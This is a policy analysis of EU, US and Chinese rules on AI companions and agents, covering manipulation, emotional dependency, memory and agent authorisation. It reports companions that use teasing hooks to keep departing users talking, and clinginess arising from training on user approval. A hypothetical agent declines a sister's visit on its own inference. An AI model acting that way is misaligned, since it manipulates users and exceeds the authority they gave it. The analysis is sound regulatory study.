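Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the European Union has no legal framework specifically for AI companions, although several general laws may apply. The most relevant to manipulation is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025 and protects adults as well as children. Its main ban has four parts, all of which must be present:

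1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that was not the provider's objective. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Loneliness is not listed, though a lawyer might argue that isolation is part of a person's social situation. The Act's preamble also recognises that harm can build up over time.

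When users tried to leave, one companion hinted that it had one more thing to say. This exploited their curiosity and kept them for an average of 98 seconds, so a regulator could argue that the first three conditions were met. But a delay that short is hardly significant harm. The regulator would have to show that such replies, repeated for months, made someone lose sleep or friendships. The trials described earlier found small average effects, which don't show what happened to any one person.

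The AI Act doesn't require companies to routinely file evidence that their AI companions comply with Article 5. National authorities have to find and investigate suspected violations, although the conversations are private. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, refers to the Act's "feeble safeguards" on manipulation and dependencies. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*, the only requirement for many chatbots beyond Article 5 is to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

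The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, requires more evidence but from fewer companies. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on models. For the most capable models, it lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must test these models for the risks, report the results to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

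The code treats manipulation mainly as a danger to society. Its definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. This would clearly include a model that could shift an election, but might not include one that leaves a few thousand lonely people more isolated. The code applies to the model, but another company or the user often sets up a companion's memory, timer and permissions.

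### Features likely to create dependency

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). The Act would deal directly with emotional dependency, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 would cover companions and general chatbots if minors can access them. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are micro or small companies, monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch such chatbots on automatically or encourage minors to use them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner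 responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

Roeingh describes an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. It encourages her to come back and talk when she feels misunderstood. Each message could pass a test that checks replies one at a time, but months of them might lead her to rely on the companion at the expense of other people. A provider would have to predict this before release. It would also have to decide when friendly conversation becomes a simulated relationship. The same feature may affect a 10-year-old differently from a 17-year-old.

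The word "likely" is also open to interpretation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot instead of a cold one produced about one additional case of apparent dependency for every 23 people. If "likely" means that most users become dependent, warmth would easily pass. If it means that some probably will, warmth would fail, because the same rate among a million users would be more than 40,000 cases. (The participants were adults and the result was only borderline significant, so this illustrates the ambiguity and does not predict what would happen to children.)

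Such a trial is probably the best evidence a provider could produce. But few parents or ethics committees would agree to give children a feature that researchers expect to harm them, and a trial before release would last weeks, while the harm may take a year to appear. A provider could instead release the feature to a random subset of its users first and follow users with and without it, stopping early if reliance rose.

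When the evidence is unclear, much would depend on who has the burden of proof. MLex's *Under-13s shouldn't be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026) summarises a report for the Commission that called for services, including AI companions, to be required to show that they are safe for minors. A feature with uncertain effects would then stay off until the provider had tested it, whereas it would stay on if regulators had to prove harm. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports bringing companions and chatbots under one framework, but calls for clearer definitions and independent verification of the protections.

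The proposal is more definite about memory. By default, a system would not be allowed to use what it learned from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. According to Roeingh, the Commission's concern is that persistent memory accumulates sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns. Two trials with adults found that memory had little effect on attachment, though neither lasted longer than a month. The proposal includes the safety exception because a chatbot that didn't remember a child's suicidal remarks from the previous evening could miss a crisis. Providers would have to work out which remarks matter for safety, and some become significant only later.

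Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover how developers train their models. Some experiments on models suggest that training on user approval could produce clinginess. If it does, a provider might remove every feature it designed to build attachment and still have a clingy companion. The proposal does cover "system behaviors", so a regulator could object to the result even if it couldn't require a change in the training.

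### Italy's fine over Replika

Regulators can use data-protection law against an AI companion company without finding that its product makes users dependent. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million after finding that it had processed users' data without a valid legal basis, given them inadequate information and failed to check their ages. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) treats age verification as the most immediate test of compliance for such companies.

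The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. It addresses the misuse of that data, and companies must be able to show that they comply. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could examine Replika's privacy notice and sign-up process without having to establish whether a particular user had become lonelier. That makes such a case much easier to prove than one under Article 5 of the AI Act. But a company could correct its privacy notice, add an age check and keep sending users guilt-inducing messages.

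### Inquiries and state laws in the United States

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, issued compulsory orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement and how they approve characters. The FTC can demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders could produce evidence that outside researchers rarely see, such as internal experiments on what keeps users talking. But they set no safety standard, and such studies can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

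Members of Congress have since introduced several bills. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* describes a bill, introduced the same month as the orders, that would regulate companions accessible to minors. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) defines a "qualified researcher" as someone with relevant expertise who can show a legitimate research purpose in the public interest. Whitford (2026) reports on a House bill from July 2026 that would require developers to regularly assess the risk that their chatbots foster emotional dependence. This requirement would be closer to the European proposal than to current state laws, which focus on suicide and on making clear that the user is talking to a machine.

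California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

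From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, and describe their procedures. The referral counts will be hard to interpret because a company can look safer by missing more people. If two companies each have 2,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year, and one detects 80% of them while the other detects 20%, the first would issue 1,600 referrals and the second 400. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to report how often the chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide, which would have been more informative, but legislators removed that requirement, along with mandatory outside audits.

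SB 243 gives users a private right of action, so they can sue without waiting for a regulator. Someone injured by a violation can claim her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but she must show that the operator broke one of the law's specific duties. If a companion chatbot made her dependent on it while displaying every required notice, she would probably have no claim under SB 243, though she could still sue on other grounds, as the families in the earlier cases did.

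**New York's companion law** took effect in November 2025. Its definition comes closer to describing an agentic companion than any other discussed here. It covers systems that remember earlier interactions, ask emotional questions without being prompted and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. They must also tell users, including adults, that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under it.

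*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares these two laws with China's draft. According to the paper, the American approach lets adults decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervenes only to prevent extremes such as suicide, while China tries to shape the relationship itself. The American laws are easier to apply because an inspector can check whether a notice appeared, but they miss the slower harms that researchers have been trying to measure, such as a user gradually withdrawing from friends.

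### Rules for systems that act

In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two other bodies issued separate guidelines on AI agents, which they define as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the guidelines as part of a wider effort to promote AI. In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), a translated interview, a CAC official names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as the main dangers.

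The guidelines divide decisions into those that only the user may make, those she may authorise the agent to make, and those the agent may make alone. Geopolitechs explains that the user keeps the right to know what the agent does and has the final say, and that the agent may not exceed her authorisation. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the guidelines also call for safeguards against addiction and emotional dependence among minors and older people. The guidelines leave much of the detail to future standards and industry self-regulation.

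The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in the proposal. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) says that these deal with manipulative design, addictive features and AI agents that act on people's behalf. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. If a companion agent coaxes someone into spending an hour with it, a regulator could therefore count that hour as a loss, even if the person suffers no diagnosable injury. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect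 people well when they deal with agents.

### One agent under each set of rules

Suppose a company sells Ruth's agent as a personal assistant. It manages her mail by day and chats with her every night, and one Friday it refuses a visit from her sister because of something Ruth said in a chat. The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply if Ruth lived where it was in force. These are interpretations of the rules' wording, and a court could disagree.

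| Rules | The nightly chats | The refusal sent to her sister |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Probably covered, because a work assistant loses its exclusion if it offers continuing emotional interaction | Not directly covered |
| China's agent guidelines | Safeguards against dependence are for minors and older people | Covered if the agent exceeded Ruth's authorisation |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Covered only if the agent manipulates her and significant harm is likely | Probably not covered, because the agent manipulated nobody |
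| GDPR | Covers the records the company keeps about her | Covers the note behind the refusal, which Ruth could have corrected |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Aimed at minors, so Ruth would benefit only if the company changed the product for everyone | Not covered |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Possibly covered as addictive or manipulative design | Possibly covered by the provisions on agents |
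| California's SB 243 | Probably covered, because the exclusion is for bots used only for purposes such as productivity | Not covered |
| New York's companion law | Probably not covered, because it excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency | Not covered |

California and New York could treat the same agent differently because California considers how people use it, while New York considers how the company designs and markets it. Ruth's agent has memory and asks unprompted questions, both of which New York's definition mentions, but the exclusion for efficiency tools may exempt it.

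The refusal is also hard to address under rules that assess chats and actions separately. The chat in which Ruth complained about her sister was harmless, and sending the email was the kind of task she had given the agent. The harm arose because the agent relied on the chat when it decided to send the email. Data-protection law comes closest to addressing this because it covers the note that connects the two, but Ruth could ask for a correction only if she knew the note existed.

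Fewer rules would apply if Ruth ran OpenClaw on her own computer. China's Interim Measures cover services provided to the public, and SB 243 covers companies that make a companion chatbot available to users. A project that publishes code may fall under neither law, and Ruth could not reasonably be expected to assess her own dependence and report it to the authorities. The AI Act generally exempts open-source systems, but not from Article 5. Even if Article 5 applied, it would be difficult to decide who was responsible for the agent, because Ruth wrote its personality and its model and timer came from different companies.

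Lawmakers could narrow the gap by basing duties on what a system does. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* concludes that the distinction between AI companions and chatbots that people use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy. Britain seems to be taking a similar view. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* describes a government plan to restrict "intimate functionalities" for under-18s in chatbots generally as well as in companion apps. The same reasoning applies to agents, since Feng and colleagues found the same mechanisms for memory and outreach in assistants and companions. A rule could require any system that stores inferences about its users to show them those inferences, and any system that messages users first to stop if they ask it to. But rules that were too broad would also cover a calendar app that remembers birthdays.

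### Whether restrictions take support from lonely people

*Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), by the US technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that bans stop young people from using chatbots for legitimate purposes and often cover general chatbots too. It adds that bans force companies to verify ages, which creates other problems. ITIF prefers better parental controls and more customisation options.

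A similar objection applies to adults who have few people to talk to. 杨 describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun whose children can't always be with her. She talks to a smart speaker every day and values its patience when her poor memory makes her repeat a question. If regulators made such products colder or more forgetful, she could lose something useful that she might not be able to replace.

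Defenders can reply that most of the rules leave companionship available. California and New York allow adults to have an AI friend or partner and mainly require notices and help in a crisis. China's Interim Measures encourage companionship services for older people. A ban on obstructing users who want to leave takes no comfort away from the others. The trials also suggest that most people would lose little from restrictions, since none of the longer trials found that a general-purpose chatbot reduced loneliness compared with not using AI. That evidence is weaker for someone like Chen, because most participants were students or ordinary adults with other people around them.

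The reply is less convincing when companies respond to a rule by withdrawing a product, as the Chinese platforms apparently did with their customised personas. Some users probably lost a companion they were fond of, and the reaction to Replika's 2023 update suggests that some of them grieved. China requires providers to announce a closure in advance where they can, which gives users time to prepare but doesn't replace the companion. A ban for minors also affects isolated teenagers, who may both need the most protection and have the most to lose.

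Researchers could use the Chinese suspension to measure these losses. If the objection is right, people who lost a persona should be lonelier some months later than similar people who kept theirs, particularly if they live alone. If companions had been replacing time with other people, those who lost a persona should be seeing more of their friends.
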